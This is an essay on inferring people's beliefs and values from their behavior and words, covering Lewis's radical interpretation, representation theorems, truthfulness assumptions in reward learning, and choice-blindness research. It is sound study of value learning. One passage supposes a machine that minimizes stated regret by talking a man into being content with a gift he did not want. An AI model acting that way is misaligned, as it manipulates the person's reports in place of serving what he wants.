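The truthfulness principle requires more than a habit of saying true things. Lewis's example is a word, "Ionlay!", that means a lion is present. Karl should want not to say it unless there is a lion, and should believe that the people he talks to want the same. When he hears it from them, he should believe there is a lion, and he should believe that they react the same way. He should also believe that they expect all this of him, or at least that they don't expect anything different. A convention of this kind requires a group of speakers.

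The principle of Manifestation comes closest to the idea that we can learn about people by listening to them. Under this principle, we should be able to infer Karl's beliefs from what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason to deceive or keep a secret. The principle covers only beliefs. Lewis rather thinks there should be a similar one for desires, but he writes that he does not quite see how to state it.

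He had trouble because, when Karl says "I want tea", manifestation lets us infer only that he *believes* he wants tea. To infer the desire itself, we must also assume that people are usually right about what they want, which is a claim about self-knowledge, not speech. A principle about requests would be more direct, since someone who says "Tea, please" normally wants tea. But it would cover only what people ask for, and they value many things that no one could give them on request.

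### Three ways to solve for Karl

Lewis compares three ways of using the principles. The first builds on Davidson's earlier work and relies heavily on speech. The interpreter makes a first guess at Karl's attitudes by charity, then uses manifestation to find out which of his own sentences Karl believes, leaving out cases where he seems to have a reason to deceive. The interpreter then adjusts beliefs and meanings together until they make Karl mostly right and his language reasonably simple. Finally, the interpreter works out Karl's desires by rationalizing everything he does. If the revised attitudes change which statements look deceptive, the interpreter repeats the process, starting from those attitudes. Lewis doubts this method is adequate, mainly because it ignores language as a social practice and neglects what behavior other than speech shows about people's beliefs.

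He favors the second method, which works in nearly the opposite order. The interpreter first works out all of Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed in our language, using only rationalization and charity. At this stage, Karl's speech is treated like any other behavior to be rationalized. The interpreter then chooses meanings for Karl's sentences that make him a party to a convention of truthfulness and keep the rules of his language simple. Finally, the interpreter translates Karl's attitudes into Karl's own words, and Manifestation should then hold automatically.

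The third method tries every complete solution at once and keeps those that fit best. Lewis thinks falling back on this method would be no great defeat, because his imaginary interpreter has unlimited patience.

On the second method, an interpreter works out what the tea drinker wants before assigning meanings to her words. At this first stage, her saying "I want tea" is evidence only in the way that pressing a button on a vending machine would be. A desire for tea gives her a good reason to make that sound to a waiter, but not to a pollster. In the pollster's case, the interpreter may conclude that she wants to avoid making the sound unless she wants tea, which is part of what a truthful speaker wants. But that conclusion requires other evidence that she wants tea, so her answer to the pollster can only confirm that she does.

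### Could two solutions both be perfect?

Lewis accepts two sorts of indeterminacy. Quine's examples convinced him that the meanings of whole sentences don't settle the meanings of their parts. He also accepts that if no solution satisfies every principle, several compromises may be equally good. The confused desires of a compulsive thief may be such a case. But he refuses to believe that two solutions could satisfy all the principles perfectly and still differ on what someone believes, desires or says. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles.

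The earlier accounts of the tea drinker are a good test once they include beliefs. Lewis's framework treats beliefs separately from desires, so a false belief can offset a reversed desire.

| Account | Rationalization | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| She likes tea and sleep, and underrates the caffeine | Satisfied: given that belief, she has good reason to drink the evening coffee | Satisfied, if her experience excuses the mistake |
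| She wants nothing | Satisfied on a technicality: if every act scores 0, every act ties for best | Violated |
| She values doing exactly what she does | Satisfied | Violated |
| She values not doing what she does | Violated | Violated |
| She wants to go without tea and lie awake, and acts backwards | Violated | Violated |
| She wants coffee at breakfast and believes the teapot holds coffee | Satisfied | Violated: she tastes it every day |

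The negated pair in the fifth row violates both principles, so it is not a counterexample to Lewis. His confidence is also consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because they ask only which accounts fit the behavior, while he also requires an account to fit six principles that go beyond the behavior.

Rationalization alone would not be enough, since four of the six accounts pass it. Charity alone would not be enough either, because it is little help with matters of taste. Some people with normal upbringings prefer tea, and others prefer coffee. We need charity to establish that she knows which pot is which, and then rationalization to infer from her choice that she prefers tea.

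Lewis trusts the principles because he takes them to define what we are talking about. Something counts as a person's desires only if it more or less fits the principles. On this view, someone who gives the negated account is misusing the word "want", much as they would misuse "bachelor" by applying it to husbands. The account does not describe a hidden possibility about what the woman wants.

This is a serious answer, but Lewis calls his refusal a credo, and no example could refute it because he would count any example as evidence of a missing principle. The answer also works best for people who make only occasional mistakes. If a woman prefers coffee but reliably takes tea out of habit, rationalization counts against attributing that preference to her. Lewis says that the principles need to hold only for the most part, but if she never breaks the habit, her choices include no exceptions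 that could correct the error.

### Interpreting a person through her kind

A later change to the theory partly solves this problem. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, admits that he had stated the problem too individualistically. If Karl is human, we should first look for the best way to interpret humans in general, and then apply it to Karl.

Lewis compares Karl with a mass-produced pocket calculator. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state counts as storing a particular number in register 17 because of the effects it normally has. One unit leaves the factory defective, and the state has different effects in it. If we looked only at that unit, we would have no reason to say that it is storing the number. Lewis thinks we would still say so, and rightly, because that is what the state is in calculators of its kind. In the same way, Karl might want fame even though nothing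 he does suggests it, because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most people.

With this change, the coffee drinker trapped by habit can count as wanting coffee however much tea she drinks, provided her brain is in the state that normally leads people to get coffee. The change also allows a real negated twin. Two women could have the same policy and opposite desires, provided that their brains differed and one of them was wired in an unusual way. An observer who knew all of P could tell them apart, but knowing only their behavior would not be enough.

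The change does not allow a whole population of negated twins. A state counts as the desire for tea because of what it usually does, so exceptions have to be rare. The change also introduces doubt about what "her kind" is. It could be humans, or people with brains organized like hers, and different choices might give different answers. Lewis says that where the best schemes of interpretation disagree, her attitudes are indeterminate. He allows that human brains might vary so much that her kind contains only her, as she is and as she might have been. In that case the correction would make little difference.

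### What a shared language rules out

Fixing meanings by convention has a similar effect on words. If a practice among English speakers determines what "tea" means, then a woman who speaks English with them means tea by it, whatever she privately associates with the sound. This rules out the last two rows of the first table, along with private reversals of "yes" and "no", of "prefer", or of the two ends of a rating scale.

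This assumption is fairly safe, because other people constantly test it. The woman hears the word as well as saying it. If "tea" meant coffee to her, she would bring coffee when her sister asked for tea, unless some further oddity made up for the difference each time. Because her language is generative, its rules build "I want tea", "Is there any tea?" and "Tea grows in Assam" from the same parts, so a reversed word would need a compensating error almost everywhere it appeared.

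The row in which she wants coffee and speaks untruthfully is still possible, and it covers two cases. She may know that she wants coffee and say otherwise, or she may be mistaken about what she wants. A convention of truthfulness limits the first case without excluding it. Speakers could not lie all the time about everything, because their words would lose the meanings that made the statements lies. But they could be insincere about one topic for as long as they liked. Suppose that everyone who opens a present says "I love it". The sentence doesn't come to mean "I have opened it", because people still use "love" with its ordinary meaning in other sentences, so what they say about the present is often false.

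The convention offers even less protection against honest mistakes. It requires speakers to want to avoid saying what is untrue, and someone who misjudges her own tastes can fully meet that requirement.

A shared language also can't rule out a reversal that everyone shares. Imagine a community whose members all choose what they dislike, except that they want to tell the truth and do so. Suppose that their word "prefer" means "like less". When the woman takes tea and says "I prefer tea", she is truthfully saying that she likes it less, and her neighbors understand her. Truthfulness, generativity, manifestation and the triangle principle all hold. Charity also holds if the interpreter is a member of the community, since it only compares Karl's desires with the interpreter's own. Of the six principles, only rationalization fails. So a shared language rules out private codes, but to conclude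 that "prefer" means prefer, we must also assume that people mostly do what they have reason to do.

### Do representation theorems close the gap?

Mathematics seems to strongly support rationalization. A representation theorem shows that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can describe her as maximizing expected utility. One axiom is that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water. The theorems of Ramsey and of the American statistician Leonard Savage also show that only one set of probabilities and utilities fits her preferences, up to a choice of units. Many philosophers took such results to mean that choices could reveal beliefs and desires together.

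Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that any existing theorem an interpreter might rely on either leaves the person's beliefs underdetermined, doesn't apply to ordinary people, or requires information that the interpreter can't get from physical facts.

Jeffrey's theorem, which both Davidson and Lewis had in mind, has the first problem. Preferences in his theory fix only the product of a sentence's probability and its desirability. In the invented example, the woman thought it 25% likely that there was tea left, with desirabilities of 3 for "There is tea left" and −1 for its negation. But a probability of 62.5%, with desirabilities of 1.2 and −2, gives the same products, 0.75 and −0.75. If we adjust the numbers for everything else in a matching way, all her preferences stay the same (provided that nothing she considers had a desirability of −2 or less to begin with). Her preferences therefore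 can't settle whether she doubts that there is any tea or expects it. They could if they had no limits, so that she could always imagine something better still, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people are like that.

In Davidson's theory, this uncertainty also affects what the speaker's words mean. His interpreter chooses translations that make the sentences she holds true actually true wherever possible. If we count her as holding a sentence true when she thinks it more than 50% likely, then she holds "There is tea left" true under one account but not under the other. The two accounts may therefore require different translations.

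Savage's theorem removes the indeterminacy by assuming much more. For every possible outcome, there must be an act that would produce it whatever the world is like. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that if someone thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, even a weakened version of this assumption requires an act with the same outcome whether or not the meteorite strikes. No such act seems possible, and it is hard to believe that people need preferences about impossible acts to have beliefs at all.

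Other theorists keep Jeffrey's framework and add to it. One proposal assumes we already know which of two things a person thinks more likely, but that is part of what the interpreter is trying to find out. Another uses preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". We can offer someone chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice between meals shows which conditional she would rather have true.

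Edward Elliott, a philosopher at Leeds, raises a more basic difficulty than these. The theorems start from a full ranking of preferences, and Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, argues that choices don't supply one. A choice shows at most which option someone likes best. To learn how she ranks the others, we would have to remove that option and she would have to notice, which would change her beliefs. In an example from Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, Karl is cycling toward another cyclist who is on the wrong side of the path. His first preference is to change lanes, his second is to keep going and let the other rider swerve, and his last is to stop. If he finds that he can't change lanes, he may suspect that the other rider can't either, and stop. His choice would then wrongly suggest that he had preferred stopping to keeping going all along.

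A numerical example from Elliott shows that the same behavior can fit opposite desires. Three possible futures differ only in what happens to a forest after the tea drinker's death, so everything she ever does or perceives is the same in all three. On one account, she gives the forest's destruction a probability of 0.1 and a value of 3, its thinning 0.2 and 6, and its survival 0.3 and 9, with the remaining probability on other futures. The average value of the three, weighted by probability, is 7. A second account swaps the figures for destruction and survival, so that she values destruction at 9 and thinks it three times as likely as survival, but the average is still 7. She would act the same way and maximize expected utility on both accounts, although she wants the forest to survive on the first and to be destroyed on the second.

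This is a harder case for Lewis than the negated pair, because rationalization can't exclude it. Lewis recognized the problem in later work and answered it by adding limits on what people can reasonably believe and want. These limits rule out, for instance, a basic craving for a saucer of mud as unintelligible.

Elliott also defends Lewis against the trilemma. Lewis never claimed that preferences alone determine beliefs and desires, so he didn't need a theorem to prove it. His principles require people to be roughly rational, not to satisfy the axioms of an ideal chooser. His interpreter can work out what Karl has perceived, which options Karl thinks he has and what Karl believes at the same time, under constraints from Karl's inputs and outputs. Elliott reports that Lewis came to think his 1974 paper "too behaviouristic". On Lewis's mature view, what matters is how inner states typically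 respond to evidence, including evidence the person never receives. For example, someone can be afraid of clowns, and be disposed to run from them, without ever encountering one.

The defense succeeds against the charge that Lewis's theory depends on the theorems. But it makes the theory rely more on the limits on reasonable belief and desire, which Lewis only sketched. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson would also want more than Lewis offers, because they hold that if Karla really is more confident of one thing than another, a successful theory must imply that she is. Lewis was content to leave much indeterminate.

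The forest example also shows what an interpreter loses by treating speech as just more behavior. If the woman says "I want the forest to outlive me", most people would take that as the best evidence of what she wants. At the first stage of Lewis's favored method, the interpreter treats it only as a sound she makes, and both accounts can explain why she makes it. Charity may favor the account on which she wants the forest to survive, but only because most of us would want that too. If she had an unusual wish about the forest, charity would count against it. Her own words could settle the matter only if the interpreter had the principle that Lewis could not state, linking what people say to what they desire.

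## What is gained by assuming that speakers are truthful

The obvious candidate for the principle Lewis could not state is that people's reports of what they value are true. This is a normative assumption, and its worth depends on how plausible it is and which accounts of a person it rules out. To see what it adds on its own, suppose the observer already knows what the speaker's words mean. When the tea drinker says "I prefer tea", the only open question is then whether she does prefer it.

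### Sincerity, self-knowledge and exceptions

A true report normally requires both sincerity and self-knowledge, meaning correct beliefs about one's own values. A guest who praises coffee she knows she dislikes lacks only sincerity. People who lack only self-knowledge are harder to catch. *Using lying to detect human values*, a post from the same online discussion as Armstrong's, suggests training a machine to recognize lies about facts and then applying it to statements about values, assuming that the two sorts of lie look alike. Even a perfect lie detector would miss people who believe their own false reports, and a reader replied that most people who claim values they plainly lack do believe what they are saying.

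The two failures can also cancel each other out. Suppose a woman actually prefers tea but believes she prefers coffee, and tells her hostess that she prefers tea just to please her. Her statement is true, even though she is insincere and mistaken about her own preference.

People can know and sincerely report a preference only if they have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that it is often doubtful that they do. In a classic survey study, people were asked the same political questions months apart, and their answers to some of them were nearly random. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined ratings of the kind that developers use to train AI systems on human judgments. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict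 on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistent answers were not just noise that averages out. Inconsistency doesn't prove that someone has no preference, since a person who picks the same answer 75% of the time may have a weak one. But if someone has no preference, an observer who assumes that her answer is true will credit her with a value she doesn't hold.

The observer also needs a rule for exceptions, because people misstate their tastes out of politeness, under pressure and in jest. Without one, a single insincere compliment would refute the assumption that speakers are truthful. Excluding "any report that something has distorted" doesn't help, because every report by the woman's negated twin could then count as an exception. A useful rule identifies exceptions by signs that an observer can recognize before knowing what the speaker values, such as who is listening and what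 depends on the answer.

Someone still has to decide which influences count as distortions. *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* describes three hypothetical cases. Buyers offer more for a product after hearing a high random number, after a compliment rather than an insult from the seller, or after a compliment rather than an insult when they know the exchange will be broadcast. The shift in price could be identical in all three cases. The post calls it a bias after the random number, perfectly rational before an audience, and something in between when the compliment or insult is private. Similarly, an observer who hears an insulted man say that he doesn't want the seller's rug has to decide whether the insult distorted his report or he really doesn't want a rug from that seller.

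Human listeners adjust for the speaker as well as the setting. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a speaker looks in a refrigerator and says that there are bananas and apples, but doesn't mention the pears. Participants attributed the omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when the speaker was not a native speaker. The experiment concerned factual reports, but a rule for exceptions to reports about values would presumably have to take account of speakers too.

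### The sword and the phone

The gift model from *Normative assumptions: regret* shows exactly what the assumption of truth adds. In that model, a man says that he is happy if he receives a sword and unhappy if he receives a phone. The number α is how much more he values the sword than the phone, and β is how much more he values saying "happy" than "unhappy", adjusted by γ after the sword and by δ after the phone. Since a rational man picks the remark with the higher score, his remarks require that

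β + γ ≥ 0 ≥ β + δ.

For an anti-rational man, both inequalities reverse.

Suppose that β = 0.1, because he slightly enjoys sounding pleased, and that γ = 0.5 and δ = −0.4. Then β + γ = 0.6 and β + δ = −0.3, which fit a rational man. Reversing all three signs gives sums of −0.6 and 0.3, which fit an anti-rational one. In either case, α could be 0.8 or −0.8.

Assuming that stated regret is accurate adds the condition α ≥ 0. This excludes the rational man who prefers the phone and lies about it, and also the negated twin of an honest sword lover. But it does not exclude the anti-rational sword lover who bungles his lie, for example with α = 0.8 and β + γ = −0.6.

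This doubt doesn't affect the choice of his next present, because both remaining men want a sword. But it shows that being accurate is different from meaning well. Suppose the observer assumes instead that the man *wants* to tell the truth, but not that he succeeds. This rules out the failed liar but again allows a different anti-rational man, with α = −0.8, who wants to complain about the sword and ends up praising it. The observer no longer knows which gift the man prefers. Lewis's convention of truthfulness concerns what speakers want and expect, so it also needs a separate assumption that people manage to do what they want. For learning someone's values, it matters more that the reports are true than that the speaker means well.

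According to the post, an assumption like this is part of the definition of what a person values, so the test is whether people would accept the resulting definition. The post hesitantly concludes that they would. One of its readers imagined a man who regrets every choice. He would say "unhappy" after either the phone or the sword, so his regret wouldn't show which he prefers. The post also warns against using stated regret alone, because a machine might then aim to minimize regret rather than to give people what they want. It could, for example, talk the man into being content with the phone.

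### Trying to get the sword

The observer can learn more if the man can influence which gift he receives. Suppose he works hard to get the sword, thinking only of the gift and not of what he will say about it, and then makes the same remarks as before. Without that assumption, a man who preferred the phone might go after the sword just to enjoy saying that he is happy with it. If his planner for acting and his planner for speaking can each be normal or reversed, four accounts fit what he does and says.

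| Acting | Speaking | What he prefers | What he wants to say after getting the sword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The sword | That he is happy, which is true, and he says it |
| Normal | Reversed | The sword | That he is unhappy, which is a lie, and he fails to tell it |
| Reversed | Normal | The phone | That he is happy, which is a lie, and he tells it |
| Reversed | Reversed | The phone | That he is unhappy, which is true, and he fails to say it |

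If his reports are accurate, he prefers the sword, which leaves the top two rows. If one planner controls both his acts and his words, the left two columns must match, which leaves the top and bottom rows. Only the top row satisfies both assumptions.

The assumption that the man's reports are accurate is enough to establish that he prefers swords. By also assuming a single planner, the observer learns how he acts. If his planner is normal, his other choices also show what he likes, including choices he never talks about. If he had tried to avoid the sword and then said he was happy with it, the same two assumptions would have led to the opposite conclusion about his planner: he wants swords but runs away from them, and he tells the truth about this when he means to lie.

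The single planner is the simpler explanation, especially if the man behaves consistently over many variations of the experiment. But people reason better in some areas of life than in others. If a man makes choices in ten areas and his planner could be normal or reversed in each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible accounts of what he values. Accurate reports about three areas settle what he values there and leave 2⁷ = 128 accounts of the rest. To reduce that number, the observer needs more reports or a reason to think that a man who acts sensibly in one area does so in another.

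Exceptions cause a similar problem. If the credibility of stated regret depends on three yes-or-no questions about the context, such as whether the giver is listening, there are eight contexts and 2⁸ = 256 rules for which of them to trust. An observer who can choose any of these rules can pick one that counts the man's context as untrustworthy, and then α can again have either sign. The post nevertheless maintains that assuming stated regret is *often* correct is still informative.

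### Speakers who are usually truthful

We can express "often correct" with probabilities. In a common model, a speaker chooses each utterance with probability proportional to exp(λ × usefulness), where λ measures how strongly usefulness guides her. If λ is 0, she chooses at random, and if λ is large and positive, she nearly always picks the most useful utterance. If λ is negative, she favors the least useful one.

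Suppose a true report has a usefulness of 1 and a false one has 0. The woman prefers either tea or coffee, and the observer initially thinks the two equally likely. If λ = 2, she reports her true preference with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. If λ = −2, the probability is about 12%.

Suppose the observer doesn't know the sign of λ and thinks both signs are equally likely. If the speaker prefers tea, the chance that she says so is the average of 88% and 12%, which is 50%. If she prefers coffee, the chance that she says "tea" is the average of 12% and 88%, which is also 50%. The observer therefore learns nothing about her preference from her report. Repeating the report doesn't help, because a truthful tea lover and a reversed coffee lover are equally likely to say "tea" any number of times in a row.

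Now suppose the observer is 90% confident that λ is positive. After n reports of "tea" and none of "coffee", the probability that she prefers tea is

(0.9 + 0.1e⁻²ⁿ) / (1 + e⁻²ⁿ).

| Reports of "tea" | Even odds on the sign | 90% confidence that she is truthful | 90% confidence, with a fresh chance of reversal each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 50% | 89.8% | 98.6% |
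| Limit | 50% | 90% | 100% |

Repetition makes it less likely that her answer was a slip, but the observer remains only 90% confident that she is truthful, so the estimate can never rise above 90%. The last column gives the estimates if the 10% chance of reversal applies separately to each report. Occasional reversals then behave like slips, and enough reports overcome them. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the observer expects a speaker's errors to be independent. Someone who asks the same question a hundred times and treats each answer as separate evidence will become far too confident if a single cause, such as shame, affects them all.

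Expectations about what people value can raise the limit. Suppose that the observer gives the two signs even odds but also asks the woman about five other preferences, each shared by 80% of people, such as preferring a warm bed to a cold floor. If she reports the common preference all five times, the probability that she is truthful rises to more than 99%, and her one report about tea then counts nearly as much as a report from a speaker the observer trusted completely. But the observer had to know what most people prefer, and could not have learned that from reports without first trusting some of them. The normative assumption is now about people's values instead of their honesty, which makes it similar to Lewis's principle of charity.

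### Speakers in reward learning

Computer scientists who build machines to learn people's goals use this kind of model widely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply it to almost everything a person might do in front of a robot. Showing the robot how to do a task, pushing its arm aside, switching it off and giving it an instruction all count as choices from a set of options. A function ψ translates each option into the robot behavior it stands for. The probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c is then

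P(c | r) = exp(λ · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(λ · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all the options c′. (Jeon and colleagues write β for the number called λ here.) The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice.

ψ maps an instruction to all the behaviors that would literally comply, each with equal probability. "Do not go into the water" is literally consistent with standing still. But a person who wanted the robot to stand still would more likely have said that, so the robot infers that she wants it to move and keep dry. Jeon and colleagues show that this reasoning is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard model in linguistics. The inference depends on the robot knowing which other instructions she considered, and they acknowledge that a wrong guess about those options can make the inference worse.

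In this model, people speak truly because they like what happens when the robot believes them. That fits "Tea, please", which gets the speaker her tea. It fits a remark to a pollster less well, because the remark leads to no robot behavior that she could care about. The model also assumes that λ is positive. Replacing λ with −λ and r with −r leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so the choice of a positive sign is a normative assumption. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

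Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied one way the model can be wrong. A person may simply do what she likes, or she may choose her behavior to teach the robot. Suppose a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If both routes are allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to take the pavement or the grass, while a teacher crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects to be taught will therefore take a walk on the pavement as strong evidence that the grass is forbidden, which is too strong an inference if the person wasn't teaching. A robot that expects no teaching learns too little from a teacher.

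Expecting teaching that isn't there turns out to be the worse mistake. Milli and Dragan prove that, when the human and the robot share a payoff, the four possible pairings rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. The human teaches, and the robot expects it.
2. The human teaches, and the robot doesn't expect it.
3. The human doesn't teach, and the robot doesn't expect it.
4. The human doesn't teach, and the robot expects it.

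The proof takes three steps. A robot that expects teaching is by definition the best partner for a teacher, so this pairing does at least as well as a teacher with a robot that doesn't expect it. That second pairing does at least as well as a non-teacher with the same robot, because teaching is defined as doing at least as well with such a robot as one would without teaching. A robot that doesn't expect teaching is by definition the best partner for a non-teacher, so the pairing of a non-teacher with a robot that expects teaching comes last.

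They then used data from an experiment in which sixty people moved through a grid of colored tiles, some of which deducted points. Some participants were just playing, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would be paid for the learner's success. As the proof predicts, the robot designed to interpret moves as teaching did worst with people who were just playing. But it also did slightly worse than the robot without that design when people *were* trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people who try to teach don't always do it the way the model describes. The teaching model fitted better than the simple one for only 70.0% of them. Simulations suggested that this explained only part of the shortfall.

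Milli and Dragan show that a more accurate model of how people speak can make inferences about their preferences worse. Suppose that of three customers who prefer tea, two say "tea" and one says "I don't mind", while of six who prefer coffee, four say "coffee" and two say "I don't mind". One waiter correctly believes that a third of coffee lovers say "I don't mind", and a second wrongly believes that two thirds do. Both know how tea lovers talk, and both wrongly assume that the two preferences are equally common. The first waiter is better at predicting what customers will say. But when a customer says "I don't mind", he thinks tea and coffee are equally likely, while the second waiter puts the odds at two to one on coffee, which is correct. The second waiter's error about speech happens to offset the error both make about how common each preference is. If that shared error were corrected,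 the first waiter would do at least as well as the second. So accurate predictions of what people say are not enough to validate a model that infers what they want.

### Learning whom to trust

Recent methods try to estimate reliability from the reports themselves, and they face the problem of the unknown sign. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each person who compares a robot's behaviors a trust score, which can be positive, close to zero, or negative. If the score is negative, the program reverses that person's judgments. The score has the same role as λ, so changing the sign of the reward function and of every score leaves the data equally probable.

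Their program gets around this by starting with no opinion about the reward and the same positive trust in everyone, so the majority sets the direction. In simulations with three reliable people and one who always favored the worse behavior, it found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable person and three contrary ones, it found the wrong direction in all 200. When the program began with strong random opinions, it found the right direction in the first case only 36% of the time. Its success therefore depends on reliable people outnumbering contrary ones and on a starting point that lets the majority prevail. If most people were contrary, collecting more reports would not reveal it.

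*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates the reliability of each report instead of each person. The weights run from 1 for a trusted report to 0 for a reversed one, with ½ for an uninformative one. Here too, reversing every report and every weight would fit the data equally well, and the method chooses between the two versions by trusting all the reports at first. This works well when only a minority of the reports are wrong. A language model trained this way did no worse as the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 30%.

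Luo and colleagues also calculate how hard it is to spot a single reversed report, even for an observer who knows the person's true preferences. If truthful reports are correct 88% of the time, as they were for the woman with λ = 2, and half of all reports are reversed, the best possible test misclassifies about 12% of reports, because the observer cannot tell a reversed report from an ordinary mistake.

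A listener can notice that a speaker is unreliable and still not respond sensibly. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three language models from 2025 build block structures from instructions that sometimes left out a color or a number. One simulated speaker left out only what the builder could infer from context, while with the other speaker, inferring from context often gave the wrong answer. GPT-5.1 reported clearly less confidence with the unreliable speaker. But when the models could ask questions for a small penalty, GPT-5.1 almost never asked either speaker, and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked both about equally often. Human participants who asked any questions asked the unreliable speaker more often (37.1% of trials against 27.5%), although they received no answers.

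A good explicit rule for exceptions can make a large difference. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) let λ vary from one judgment to the next. A language model estimates how likely a known bias is to have affected each judgment, and the method gives suspicious judgments less weight. They tested it on questions with known answers, using simulated raters who favored the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed λ answered about 1.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.6% for one trained with a variable λ and 42.4% for one not trained on the ratings.

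The improvement depended on how well the judging model detected the exceptions. For the 21 biases that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the gain over the fixed λ was above 80 percentage points. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. On some biases the judging model's outputs were systematically reversed, so Horter and colleagues checked them against twenty labeled examples of each bias and flipped them where necessary. They could do this because questions about probability and sunk costs have correct answers. There is no such set of answers for checking whether a woman prefers tea, and she seems to be the person best placed to provide one.

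## How well people know their own values

A sincere speaker says what she believes, so her report of her values is only as accurate as her beliefs about them. The tea drinker could sincerely say "I prefer tea" but have misjudged her own taste and actually prefer coffee. If we also assume that she knows her own values, it follows that she prefers tea.

Psychologists have spent half a century studying how well people know themselves. Most of their experiments test whether people know why or how they made a choice, rather than what they value. A tea drinker could know that she prefers tea without knowing why.

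### Naming the causes of a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. Some subjects didn't notice something that had influenced them, and others noticed it but didn't realize it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behavior mostly by relying on general ideas about what causes such behavior, much as an onlooker would.

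In a famous study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare add that no shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers asked about it directly.

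These shoppers were wrong about their planner, but they may still have been right about their reward function. A bias toward the right-hand end of a table is part of the planner, and a shopper who doesn't notice it can still know that she values soft stockings. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stocking study, similarly argues that sceptics about introspection are wrong about what it should be able to reveal.

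*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports an experiment that comes closer to values. Students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent and was warm in one interview and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group thought his accent and manner had made them dislike him, when in fact disliking him had made them find his accent and manner irritating. They may have been right that the accent irritated them at that moment, but an observer who concluded that they disliked European accents in general would have misunderstood them.

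Ericsson and Simon (1980) answered the sceptics in *Verbal Reports as Data* with a theory of how people produce verbal reports. In their model, someone who thinks aloud puts into words the information she is attending to in short-term memory. According to Psych Safety's summary, also titled *Verbal Reports as Data*, they argued that such reports are reliable but become unreliable when a question forces people to guess at processes they never attended to. They later reviewed evidence that people can, in some circumstances, voice their thoughts without changing the course of their thinking.

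By this standard, the shoppers could hardly have succeeded, since they had presumably paid no attention to position. A woman who thinks "no coffee, I want to sleep" as she orders can report that thought. Saying what she values in general is harder, because she has to sum up many occasions she no longer has in mind. Ericsson and Simon's theory therefore gives more support to reports of passing thoughts than to reports of values.

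### Defending a choice one did not make

If people know anything about their preferences, they should know which of two things they chose a few seconds ago. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

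Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Even with unlimited time and less similar faces, they noticed at most 27% of swaps. Adding the swaps that people identified only in an interview afterwards brought the overall figure to no more than 26%. Raters found the explanations of swapped choices just as emotional, specific and confident as the explanations of real ones. Some participants cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally chosen, praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a swap.

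*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) calls this effect choice blindness and presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research. The stocking study showed only that position had influenced the shoppers as a group. In the face experiment, the researchers knew what each person had chosen, so they could identify individuals who gave reasons that could not have explained their choice. An observer who believed those reasons would have inferred the opposite of the preference the person had just shown.

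Later experiments found the effect with sounds, textures, tastes, smells, and political and moral opinions. But the false preference often doesn't last. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, then showed them three of their ratings, each altered by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants missed about 41% of the alterations. After they learned that some ratings were false and tried to recall the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases.

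In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many participants notice the swap but say nothing. They ran the experiment on a computer with color photographs, swapping eight choices for each of 41 people. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps. After the researchers explained the deception, participants correctly picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Ten people never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the false outcomes were part of the experiment.

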